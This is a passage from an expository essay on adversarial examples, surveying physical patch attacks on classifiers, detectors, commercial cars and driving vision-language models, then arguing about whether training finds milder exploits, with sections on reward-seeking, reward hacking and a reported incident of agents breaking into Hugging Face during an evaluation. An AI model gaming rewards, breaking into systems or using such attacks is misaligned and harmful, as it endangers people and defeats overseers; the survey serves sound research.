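| 3D-printed turtle, target "rifle", 100 photographs | 82% |
| 3D-printed baseball, target "espresso", 100 photographs | 59% |

Athalye and colleagues report that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, so resisting rotation alone takes a smaller one than resisting rotation, shifting and rescaling together. By their colour measure, the average change was about 100 times as large for the 3D models as for the flat pictures, although the two tests used different objects and set the penalty $\lambda$ differently. Some ranges are too wide for any adversarial example to work. For example, none could survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

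They also found in preliminary tests that ordinary universal perturbations don't necessarily remain effective when the viewpoint changes. Park and colleagues later found that universal perturbations kept part of their effect when shifted, but a shift is a milder change than those a camera introduces. Working on many photographs and working from many viewpoints are therefore different requirements, and a printed patch has to meet both.

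The turtle result applied to classifiers, but Lu's group had asked about detectors. In December the group reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) that it had fooled YOLO and a second detector across whole video sequences, and with physical objects. Physical attacks could therefore survive the viewpoint changes that the first paper had suggested might defeat them, but only with large perturbations.

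### From many views to many scenes

The turtle's colours had to work on one object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used a variant of the same method to find a sticker that works in any scene. Their patch operator $A(p, x, l, t)$ takes a patch $p$, transforms it by $t$ (by rotating and rescaling it, say) and pastes it into the picture $x$ at location $l$. If $m$ is a mask equal to 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, then

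$$A(p,x,l,t) = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot p_{t,l},$$

where $p_{t,l}$ is the transformed patch in its place and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The best patch for a target label $\hat y$ is

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T,\; l \sim L}\Big[\log \Pr\big(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t)\big)\Big].$$

The expectation now runs over pictures, transformations and locations together, so one pattern has to serve every combination of the three.

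The formula sets no limit on how far a pixel may change. Under the usual universal budget of 10/255, a pixel value of 0.2 can rise to about 0.24, while a patch can replace it with 1. If a patch covers 5% of a picture 224 pixels on a side and changes each value there by 0.4, the change has an L2 norm of about 35, more than twice that of a universal perturbation that changes every value in the picture by 10/255. A patch also hides whatever is beneath it, but because its location is random, the attacker can't rely on it to cover anything in particular.

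Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet networks: Inception-V3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They optimised one patch on all five and tested it on the same five. They also optimised patches on a single network, and on four networks with the fifth held out for testing. At each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions into 400 random test pictures and counted how often the network answered "toaster". The optimised patches produced that answer far more often than the control, a photograph of a real toaster.

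In the best-known demonstration, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence, then as "toaster" with 99% confidence once the printed sticker was placed on the table. The patch was much less effective on Demitasse, a commercial image-recognition app that Brown and colleagues had no access to during optimisation. It had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They suggest this may be because they had not adjusted its colours for printing. They also advise anyone who prints the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

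They acknowledge that a universal patch has to be much larger than an attack on one picture. They cite earlier work that fooled a network on most CIFAR-10 pictures by changing a single pixel, about 0.1% of each picture's area. The two attacks also differ in nearly every other way, so the difference in area can't be put down to universality alone. The one-pixel attacker accepted any wrong label out of ten, knew the network, and chose the best pixel for each picture. The patch had to produce one chosen label out of a thousand, at a random position, and in the hardest test on a network that hadn't been used to make it.

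### More than a picture of a toaster

The toaster patch looks vaguely like a shiny, distorted toaster, which fits the idea that shared attacks come to depict their target. But a photograph of a real toaster was less effective than the patch, even though it looks more like a toaster. The patch therefore didn't work only because it looks like a toaster to people.

Brown and colleagues attribute the result to how people label training images. A photograph may contain several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so the network learns to identify the most prominent object. The patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. They predicted that a detector, which identifies objects separately, would find a toaster where the patch is, without changing its output for the rest of the scene. The captions that Huang and colleagues collected, in which a shark from the perturbation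 appeared over a real city, are consistent with this explanation.

The toaster photograph could have been a stronger control, since only the patch came from a long search. Choosing the best of thousands of toaster photographs might close part of the gap between them.

The errors on Athalye and colleagues' printed objects also suggest that these patterns contain evidence about the target class. When the network did not classify the turtle as a rifle, its most common labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle". It often classified the baseball that was meant to be an espresso as "coffee" or "bakery". If the patterns merely pushed the picture over the nearest decision boundary, there would be no reason to expect these errors to be related to the target.

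Still, a patch can work without looking like its target. Brown and colleagues optimised a patch in the shape of a peace sign to resemble a tie-dye pattern, and it kept much of its effectiveness. Evidently, an attacker can choose how a patch looks to people and still make it work in many scenes.

Ordinary objects can also serve as patches. In *Activation Atlas*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped the combinations of features that an ImageNet classifier responds to, and used the map to guess which objects would mislead it. Pasting a baseball into a picture of a grey whale could change the classifier's answer to "great white shark", apparently because the red stitching resembles a shark's mouth. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries Are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2022) searched over the internal settings of an image generator instead of over pixels, to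 make patches out of whole visual features. They used these patches to guess which features the classifier wrongly associated with a class, then tested the guesses by pasting natural photographs into other pictures.

A patch can look natural without looking like evidence for the target class. A baseball looks perfectly normal and anyone can recognise it, but nobody would take it as a sign of a shark. Judged by resemblance to the target class, the baseball is a more extreme exploit than a patch with a crude shark on it.

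### What one patch for many signs gives up

Benchmarks have replaced tests on a handful of photographs. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) provides ready-made patches, optimised to work on several networks, and tests them on 127 models. To make tests realistic, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built *REAP* from 14,651 road signs in real street photographs. They estimated the angle and lighting of each sign and wrote software that draws any patch onto it as it would appear there. In their tests, the attacker knows the detector and makes one patch for each class of sign. An attack succeeds if the detector finds the sign without the patch but misses or mislabels it with the patch.

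They also made a separate patch for each sign, which directly measures how much effectiveness is lost by sharing one patch across signs. The patch is 10 inches square, and all three detectors had been adversarially trained against patches.

| Detector | One patch per class of sign | One patch per sign |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.1% | 16.0% |
| YOLOF | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| DINO | 0.1% | 2.7% |

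Sharing one patch across signs, instead of making one for each, lowers the success rate by 3 to 11 percentage points. On Faster R-CNN, that drop eliminates two thirds of the successful attacks. But at least 72% of signs resisted even a patch made for them individually, so most failures have some other cause. Hingun and colleagues report no such comparison for ordinary detectors, and the result could differ for them. The detectors tested here had been trained on patches made for individual signs, which may have weakened that kind of attack in particular.

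A patch may also have to work at any position. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to produce targeted patches that stay close to an ordinary-looking image. They used a heat map from a separate network to place each patch where it would influence the classification most. With this placement, a patch covering 2% of the picture succeeded against ResNet-50 on 97.75% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 4.98% at random positions. For Swin-B/16, a vision transformer, the rates were 99.30% and 6.71%. When the patch covered 8% of the picture, random placement still succeeded on only 8.73% of pictures against ResNet-50, but on 87.91% against another transformer, ViT-B/16.

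These drops probably overstate how much effectiveness a patch must lose to work at random positions. The generator was trained with patches placed only at the peak of the heat map, whereas Brown and colleagues trained their patches at random positions, and those patches worked there. Kazoom and colleagues' figures show how badly a patch can fail under a condition its training left out, as Lu and Athalye also found with distance.

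### Light, ink and cameras

Hingun and colleagues compared their realistic signs with a simpler simulation common in earlier work, which pastes one clean, artificial sign onto random backgrounds and rotates it by up to 15 degrees. The detectors in this comparison had ordinary training, and a version of the benchmark grouped the signs into 11 classes by shape and size. The large attack uses two 10-by-20-inch patches.

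| Detector | Small patch, simple simulation | Small patch, realistic | Large patches, simple simulation | Large patches, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

Lighting explains much of the gap. The software draws a patch $P$ as $\alpha P + \beta$, with the contrast $\alpha$ and brightness $\beta$ estimated from the sign. Omitting this step raised the success rate by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN, much more than simplifying the angles did.

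The loss of contrast seems a likelier cause than a failure to prepare for varied light, because adding random colour changes and noise to the optimisation made no real difference. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a patch that runs from black to white on the attacker's screen covers only half that range in the photograph. Poor light therefore reduces the range of pixel values the attacker can use, and optimisation cannot restore it because a printed sticker cannot reflect more light than falls on it.

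Some of the gap still comes from requiring one patch to work on every sign in a class. In the simple simulation those signs are identical, but a real class such as "circle" contains thousands of signs with different designs, sizes and amounts of dirt.

Printing need not weaken an attack much if the attacker plans for it. Athalye and colleagues found large colour errors in 3D printing, so they included random colour errors in their transformations. Their printed turtle did about as well as the average simulated object. The baseball did worse, but success rates varied so much between simulated objects (a standard deviation of 22 points) that two printed objects provide little evidence of a loss from printing. Athalye and colleagues expected that a more accurate printer would have allowed a smaller perturbation. Printing errors, like varied viewpoints, therefore increase the size of the perturbation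 more than they reduce its success rate.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, tested a universal patch both digitally and as printed stickers on shop products. In the digital test, a patch covering 0.4% of the picture reduced the accuracy of the network it was made for to 5.42% across 200 kinds of product. A patch optimised on only half of the product classes was nearly as effective, reducing accuracy to 7.23%. Other networks kept more of their accuracy, with ResNet-101 at 22.24%, AlexNet at 31.68% and VGG-16 at 73.72%.

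They then stuck printed patches on four products, photographed them from five angles and four distances, and submitted the pictures to two Chinese shopping platforms. Accuracy fell from 100% to 56.25% on Taobao and from 95% to 55% on JD. The error rate of about 45% is much lower than the 95% on the original network, but it is well within the range that the patch produced on unfamiliar networks without any printing. The unknown model alone could therefore explain why the patch was less effective.

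### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported printed signs that consistently misled the sign-recognition system of one commercial car in real driving. For several years, each such test covered only one car model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, then tried three published attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. The stickers were meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign from the car. Since carmakers keep their networks secret, the researchers computed each attack on two public detectors and hoped it would also work on the cars.

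That gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, and they tested each one three times at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved the stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on unfamiliar academic models.

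Wang and colleagues suspect that memory is a major reason. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, and kept it in memory for at least a minute if they had not yet driven past it. A hiding attack on such a car has to succeed at every moment of the approach. If the approach contains $m$ moments long enough for a detection, and the attack works at moment $j$ with probability $f_j$, then

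$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P(\text{fake sign appears}) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j).$$

If an attack has an 80% success rate at each of five moments, hiding a real sign works 33% of the time, because the attack must succeed at all five, and making the car see a false sign works 99.97% of the time, because it only has to succeed at one. The requirement to work from many viewpoints can therefore be very strict or hardly matter. Expectation over transformation maximises the average across views, so it optimises for neither case.

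They applied the hiding formula to printed attacks photographed outdoors from up to 30 metres:

| Attack | Average per frame, known network | Whole approach, known network | Average per frame, other networks | Whole approach, other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

On its own network, RP2 hid the sign in every frame between 25 and 30 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and that one weak stretch is enough to make the attack fail. The formula probably underestimates the chance of hiding the sign throughout, because it treats the moments as independent, whereas a patch that works at one moment is likely to work at the next.

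Memory also can't explain most of the attacks' failures on the road. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on the stop sign, and the only car that any attack fooled had it. The likelier cause is the unknown network, together with whatever else the manufacturer's system does to the picture. In the table, SIB's per-frame score already falls 48 points when the attack moves to an unfamiliar academic network, with no memory involved.

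### Driving and robot models since 2025

In older driving systems, an error in one part may never affect how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier tests in which a detector missed more than 70% of its targets and the complete system still drove normally, because tracking and planning compensated. Newer systems often use a single network to go from camera images to a planned path, without a separate sign detector, so an attack on that network faces fewer such obstacles.

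*Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded drives to test a universal patch on several planning networks. For DiffusionDrive, one of these networks, the share of cases with a dangerously short time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. In a separate test on a single drive, the patch mainly caused frontal collisions and never made vehicles leave the road or drive the wrong way. The effect is serious but much smaller than the near-total success of universal perturbations on ImageNet.

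*Beyond Crash* (2026) reports that a physical vehicle instructed to drive straight ahead instead followed an attacker's whole sequence of "left", "straight" and "right" patches in both test environments. The attacker showed the patches on a phone screen, which avoids the problem of ink and poor light, and each patch had to produce only one kind of steering. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) made a single patch for models that turn camera images and natural-language instructions into robot movements. They found that it also worked on other models, tasks and viewpoints, including in physical trials.

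The most detailed figures on using the same patch against different models come from a simulator. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) attacked three models that describe a road scene in words and recommend an action. The patch, placed on a bus shelter, was meant to make the models recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing. The researchers made one patch for each model and one for all three, using only the models' answers, about 6,000 per patch, without gradients.

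| Patch made for | Success on Dolphins | Success on OmniDrive | Success on LeapVAD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% | 65.5% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| All three | 64.3% | 69.8% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

Each model fails 77.4% of the time on average when attacked with its own patch. The average failure rate is 11.5 points lower with the patch designed for all three models, but only about 6 points lower with the patch made for OmniDrive alone. About half of the 11.5-point drop therefore came from the search failing to find a better shared patch. Each figure is based on five simulated runs, so the remaining drop could easily be smaller or larger than measured.

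## What follows for training a network's weights

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their universal perturbations of 2016 from 10,000 pictures. Training on ImageNet has to find one set of weights that works on about 1.28 million. If exploits get milder as they have to work on more inputs, training should produce very mild ones. Spelled out, the argument goes:

1. An attack on one input can be extreme. It needs only a tiny change, nearly always succeeds and looks like static.
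2. An attack that must work on many inputs is less extreme. It needs a larger change or fails more often, and its pattern may start to resemble the target class.
3. The number of inputs explains the difference.
4. A network's weights have to work on even more inputs than a universal perturbation does.
5. So the exploits that training finds should be milder still.

If this is right, a classifier might learn to recognise horses by a photographer's watermark, which a person could spot, but not by a faint texture that nobody would notice. The argument is weak where it generalises from perturbations to weights. A universal attack differs from a single-input attack mainly in the number of inputs, but training weights also differs from optimising a perturbation in what the optimiser can adjust and usually in the objective.

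### A perturbation as a change to the weights

The comparison between perturbations and weights is more than an analogy. The first layer of a network multiplies the picture $x$ by a table of weights $W$ and adds a list of constants $b$, called biases. Adding a universal perturbation $v$ gives

$$W(x+v)+b = Wx + (b + Wv).$$

The term $Wv$ is the same for every picture, so the perturbation has the same effect as changing the biases from $b$ to $b + Wv$. Take a unit with two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5. The perturbation (0.1, −0.1) adds 0.3 to its output on every picture, just as raising the bias to 0.8 would. We can't rewrite a set of single-input attacks this way, because the bias would have to change with each picture.

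The change is restricted, since the new biases must differ from the old ones by $Wv$ for some $v$ within the budget. In a convolutional network there is a further complication. Each filter has one bias for the whole picture, while $Wv$ varies from place to place. The first layer of ResNet-50 applies 64 filters at 112 × 112 positions, which gives 802,816 outputs. Reproducing a universal perturbation there would take a separate bias for each output, and the standard network has no such weights. The perturbation is therefore equivalent to a weight change in a slightly larger network. (A uniform tint is an exception, since it has the same effect everywhere except near the edges of the picture.)

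In a vision transformer, the weights needed are already there. ViT-B/16 cuts a picture into 196 tiles, each 16 pixels square with 768 values. It multiplies each tile $x_i$ by a matrix $E$ and adds a position embedding $p_i$, a learned list of 768 numbers that identifies the tile's place in the picture. With a perturbation, this becomes

$$E(x_i+v_i)+p_i = Ex_i + (p_i + Ev_i).$$

A universal perturbation therefore shifts each tile's position embedding by $Ev_i$. The tiles' position embeddings contain 196 × 768 = 150,528 numbers, as many as the picture. If $E$ can be inverted, every possible shift of these embeddings corresponds to one perturbation. Anyone who can edit the weights could permanently build a universal perturbation into the model, without altering the pictures.

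The equivalence is not quite exact when the attacker clips the altered picture to the valid range. A pixel that is already white can't get brighter, so the change that reaches the network depends on the picture. With a budget of 10/255, this affects only pixel values within 10/255 of either end of the scale.

Training the embeddings directly would also follow a different path to a solution than optimising the pixels. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to a position embedding, the gradient with respect to the tile's perturbation is $E^\top g$. A plain gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the embedding by $-\eta g$ if taken on the embedding itself, but by $-\eta EE^\top g$ if taken on the pixels. Optimising the pixels therefore favours the directions that $E$ amplifies most.

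Universal attacks on transformers in effect train a small share of the network's weights, the position embeddings, to cause errors on as many pictures as possible while keeping the change within a limit. The results show how much damage a small change to those weights can do. Ordinary training adjusts all the weights, so it can reach every solution available to a perturbation and many others.

### Shared perturbations that do useful work

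A shared change to the input can also make a network perform a new task. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, showed this with ImageNet classifiers, without changing their weights. They put a small picture, such as a handwritten digit, in the middle of a full-size image and optimised the pixels around it. They used the same surrounding pixels, the "program", for every digit. They assigned each digit an arbitrary ImageNet label, so "tench", a kind of fish, might stand for zero.

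If $h(y)$ is the ImageNet label assigned to digit $y$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the digit placed in an otherwise empty image, the program $v$ solves

$$\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log P\big(h(y) \mid \tilde{x} + v\big)\big].$$

This objective differs from the universal attack's only in that the target label depends on the input. The reprogrammed classifiers identified more than 90% of new digits correctly, counted squares in a picture, and classified roughly 60% to 70% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Networks with random weights were much harder to reprogram, so the program evidently relies on features the network learned in its original training.

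In *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models* (2022), Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues used the idea to adapt models. Their visual prompt is a frame 30 pixels wide along the edges of a 224-by-224-pixel image. They trained the frame's 69,840 values and kept the CLIP model's weights, about 150 million of them, fixed. Training the frame on a new dataset often made CLIP much better at classifying that dataset's images.

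These perturbations had no tight budget, so they provide little evidence about how small a useful program can be. The user of a visual prompt and the attacker run nearly the same optimisation, and the objective determines whether the result is a tool or an attack.

### How much freedom the weights have

The argument from inputs to weights is based on the number of inputs and leaves out the number of values the optimiser can adjust. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, 170 times the number of values in a perturbation.

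| What the optimiser adjusts | Adjustable values | Inputs | Values per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single-input attack | 150,528 | 1 | 150,528 |
| A universal perturbation, small base set | 150,528 | 500 | 301 |
| A universal perturbation, base set of 2016 | 150,528 | 10,000 | 15 |
| The weights of ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 1.28 million | 20 |
| A universal perturbation, all of ImageNet | 150,528 | 1.28 million | 0.12 |

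By this count, ResNet-50 has slightly more adjustable values per input than the universal perturbations of 2016 had. The extrapolation would be much more convincing if the network had only 0.12 weights per training picture.

Counting values is crude because some are more useful than others. A perturbation adds the same amount to the first layer on every picture. A weight multiplies part of the input, so its contribution changes with the picture. Weights can therefore more easily have different effects on different pictures.

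*Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed how far that can go by training standard networks in the usual way on pictures with random labels. On CIFAR-10, the networks fitted all 50,000 labels. On ImageNet, Inception-V3 fitted 95.2% of them, or about 1.2 million. Accuracy on new pictures was no better than chance. By comparison, Fort's perturbations could give about 160 pictures their random labels, although a longer search might have increased that number.

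"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" proves that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ different inputs with $d$ values each. For ImageNet, that is about 2.7 million weights, roughly a tenth of what ResNet-50 has. So a network can work on every training picture without finding a sensible rule, because it could in principle learn a separate trick for each one.

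When trained on the correct labels, though, the same kinds of network classify new pictures well, so they can't be relying only on separate tricks. The random-label experiment shows that wide sharing doesn't rule out extreme solutions, but not that training usually ends in one.

A more direct objection is that one set of weights can compute a different exploit for each input. In the 2023 comparison of universal attacks, each generator used a single set of weights to produce a different perturbation for each picture, and the best one fooled the classifiers on nearly 99% of pictures.

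### Errors that training leaves behind

A network can also classify millions of inputs correctly and still get a few wrong. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors in 10 million tests. But its decision boundary was an ellipsoid with most of its axes the wrong length, so it still mislabelled some points on the spheres.

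A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose the network calculates

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i x_i^2$$

and assigns a point to the outer sphere if $S$ is above 1. To be right everywhere, every $a_i$ has to be between about 0.59 and 1. Now let there be 500 dimensions, with $a_1 = 3$ and every other $a_i = 0.8$. On the inner sphere, the squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so $x_1^2$ averages 1/500 and $S$ is usually about 0.804. The network makes a mistake only if $x_1$ is larger than about 0.30 in size, nearly seven times its typical value. That happens less than once in a billion random points. But the point that lies exactly on the first axis has $S = 3$, and the network gets it wrong with a wide margin.

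Training on more random points would rarely reveal the error, because the million inputs the weights have to work on almost never test the first axis by itself. An attacker who follows the gradient can find that axis quickly.

Real classifiers also rely on non-robust features, which Park and colleagues showed in retraining experiments to be useful across many ordinary pictures. Weights that have to work on a whole training set can therefore still respond to patterns that look like static.

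Whether this counts as an exploit depends on the intended task. If the task is to label ordinary photographs correctly, a network that uses a reliable texture people can't see is doing what its designers asked. But if the task is to recognise a bird by the features people use, the network is taking a shortcut, since the texture bears little resemblance to those features. The second reading seems more relevant here because, if the argument is right, shared exploits should look less strange to people.

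### Exploits that the objective rewards

An attacker searches for errors, while training lowers a loss, so training favors an exploit only if the objective rewards it. In a training set without watermarks, responding to watermarks would not lower the loss. If every horse photograph has a watermark, adding more such photographs strengthens the exploit, because using the watermark lowers the loss on each one. Whether training favors an exploit depends on how often using the flaw in the data or the reward improves the objective, and a larger training set need not make that less frequent.

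Training can also spread behaviour that the objective never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied this in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that scored well. They give every answer a trait score $s$, such as 1 if it agrees with the user's suggestion and 0 if it does not. Let $\omega$ be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average trait level $T$ then changes by

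$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The covariance measures whether the update favoured answers with the trait. The remaining term measures how a given answer's score changes, and it is zero if the trait depends only on the prompt and the answer.

If a model agrees with the user in 30% of its answers, and an update multiplies the probability of each of those answers by 1.2, agreement rises to 36%. The covariance between agreement and the multiplier is 0.06. This is true even if the reward was for a different trait that those answers happened to share.

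Soubki and colleagues first checked this in an artificial setting with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the answers and not on the trait, which was correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the model was rewarded only for being correct. Each run used 1,600 questions with eight responses to each. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

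Following the suggestion earned reward by itself here. With four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, while copying a suggestion that is right half the time scores 50%. Copying is therefore a good strategy on every question for a model that is poor at arithmetic. It is also an exploit, because the model can score well without doing the sum. Having to work on 1,600 questions did not make this exploit milder. A trick that gave the answer to only one question would have earned far less reward.

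### Variety and reward-seeking

This suggests, as an alternative to the original argument, that sharing weights across inputs removes exploits that work on only a few inputs and strengthens those that work on many. The main example in recent work is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will get a high score and does that. Asking "what will the grader accept?" can help a model on nearly every test, while knowing one test's quirks helps only on that test.

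*Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model, sets out when this should happen. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reward-seeking and those that do not. Let $p$ be the share that do, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the average reward with and without it. Leaving out several terms, the model behaves like the replicator equation from evolutionary theory:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(r_1 - r_0).$$

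Reward-seeking spreads as long as it earns more reward. But the model also gets better at each task directly, which reduces the advantage, so the outcome depends on whether reward-seeking or direct skill improves faster. If the habit of thinking about reward carries over between training environments, meaning separate tasks with their own rewards, then adding environments strengthens it, because success in each one reinforces it in the rest, while a trick that works in only one environment is reinforced only there.

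The essay predicts that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training becomes more varied. Even if it is very rare at the start, enough variety can make it dominant. In simulations, more variety was required when the initial share of reward-seeking was smaller, and the relationship was nearly linear on a log-log plot.

The prediction depends on the strong assumptions that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and that it carries over between environments at least as well as direct skill does. It also assumes that both approaches can eventually achieve a perfect score and that practice at one doesn't improve the other. The essay calls some of its assumptions unrealistic. A commenter objected that the essay's model leaves out the added reasoning about reward, which might not be worthwhile if the network still needs the direct skill for each task. The commenter also pointed out that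 arithmetic carries over between tasks too, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward.

The arithmetic example shows that varied training favours any strategy that works widely, including doing the task properly. If the rewards are accurate in every environment, doing the task properly may be the most general strategy available. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the rewards don't match the intended task, or where thinking about the grader helps a model work out what the task is.

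Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops the idea into a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. More environments mean fewer attempts at each one, so a trick that works in only one environment gets less practice, while a general strategy gets as much as before.

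This would make exploits less extreme in one way and more extreme in another. A reward-seeker may behave exactly as its designers intended throughout training. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which is getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. For example, a model might decide not to cheat on a programming test because the grader would probably notice. That model is seeking reward without hacking, and its work looks normal.

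According to Meinke, the danger is how such a model behaves when it expects no grader, or one it can fool. Meinke cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Training had surely never rewarded that break-in, but it could have rewarded the general habit of looking for a higher score. On this interpretation, the weights contained a strategy that worked on many training tasks, and the agents used it to find a new exploit in one particular situation. That is more like a generator producing a new perturbation for each picture than like a fixed universal pattern.

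It is less clear how reliably training produces reward-seekers. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of the o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader and another authority wanted different things. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways besides the variety of their training, so the difference in results neither supports nor refutes the prediction about variety.

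There is also evidence that variety earlier in training can reduce exploits. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) trained models to do tasks on a computer's command line. In one setup, reinforcement learning raised scores on tasks like those in training but lowered them elsewhere, mainly because the agents learned to stop too early. When training started from a model that had first learned from more diverse examples, performance improved instead. The suggested reason is that this model could already solve the tasks, so it had less to gain from shortcuts.

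In the toy model, this would be a smaller difference between $r_1$ and $r_0$. It doesn't contradict the prediction, which is about variety during reinforcement learning. But "more varied training" is too vague for us to tell whether exploits become more or less likely.

### Whether training is an adversary

Some of the disagreement is about whether we can learn anything about training from attacks. Quintin Pope, a critic of several pessimistic arguments about AI, says that the laws governing training "are not adversaries". An attacker studies a system and looks for ways to break it, while gradient descent follows the same rule whatever the designers do. Pope accepts that a misaligned AI could work against its designers once it existed, but says this is a separate matter from the process that created it.

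Pope also thinks researchers have made great progress on training models that do not game their specifications, mainly by starting from large pretrained models. For example, with enough pretraining, the language model RoBERTa went from learning superficial shortcuts in a limited set of examples to generalising by the appropriate grammatical rule.

If Pope is right, the extremeness of single-input attacks is a poor guide to what training will find, because an attacker deliberately searches for the worst case and training does not. This challenges the starting point of the argument from inputs to weights but gives some support to its conclusion. Training might find milder exploits because it doesn't search for severe ones, regardless of how many inputs the weights have to work on.

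A commenter replying to Pope agreed that training is neutral but thought this mattered less than Pope did. Training searches for a program that does well on a particular loss function and training set. If most choices of these lead to a misaligned AI, a neutral search will still usually produce one. This also gives a reason to doubt that exploits will be mild because the weights are shared across many inputs, since a neutral search keeps a severe exploit as readily as a mild one if both score equally well.

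Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers Pope was criticising, also treats gradient descent as neutral, but in a 2018 comment quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, he expects it to produce "weird squiggles" in what a network learns. These are inputs that look typical of the training data but on which the network goes badly wrong. He expects them to remain even with more computing power, within realistic limits. The sphere experiment is a small example of such a squiggle, found by an ordinary training procedure without an adversary.

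Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the networks might lack capacity. Classifying every slightly altered picture correctly probably takes a larger network than classifying most natural pictures correctly. Christiano expected adversarial training to work with enough capacity and data. This complicates the objection about free values, because extra weights would then help remove exploits if training also included the inputs that expose them.

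Pope made a related proposal about rewards, using ice cream as an example. People evolved to like sugar and fat, and those who ate ice cream found it rewarding and went back for more. Pope concluded that designers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. One commenter asked whether this just meant using the true reward function, which is the hard part. Another objected that an AI might encounter a harmful but attractive option only after training, just as ice cream did not exist while human tastes were evolving.

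That last objection applies however many inputs the weights were trained on. Sharing weights across inputs can remove an exploit only if the exploit raises the loss on some training input. An exploit that becomes available only after training didn't raise the loss on any of them, so sharing can't remove it.
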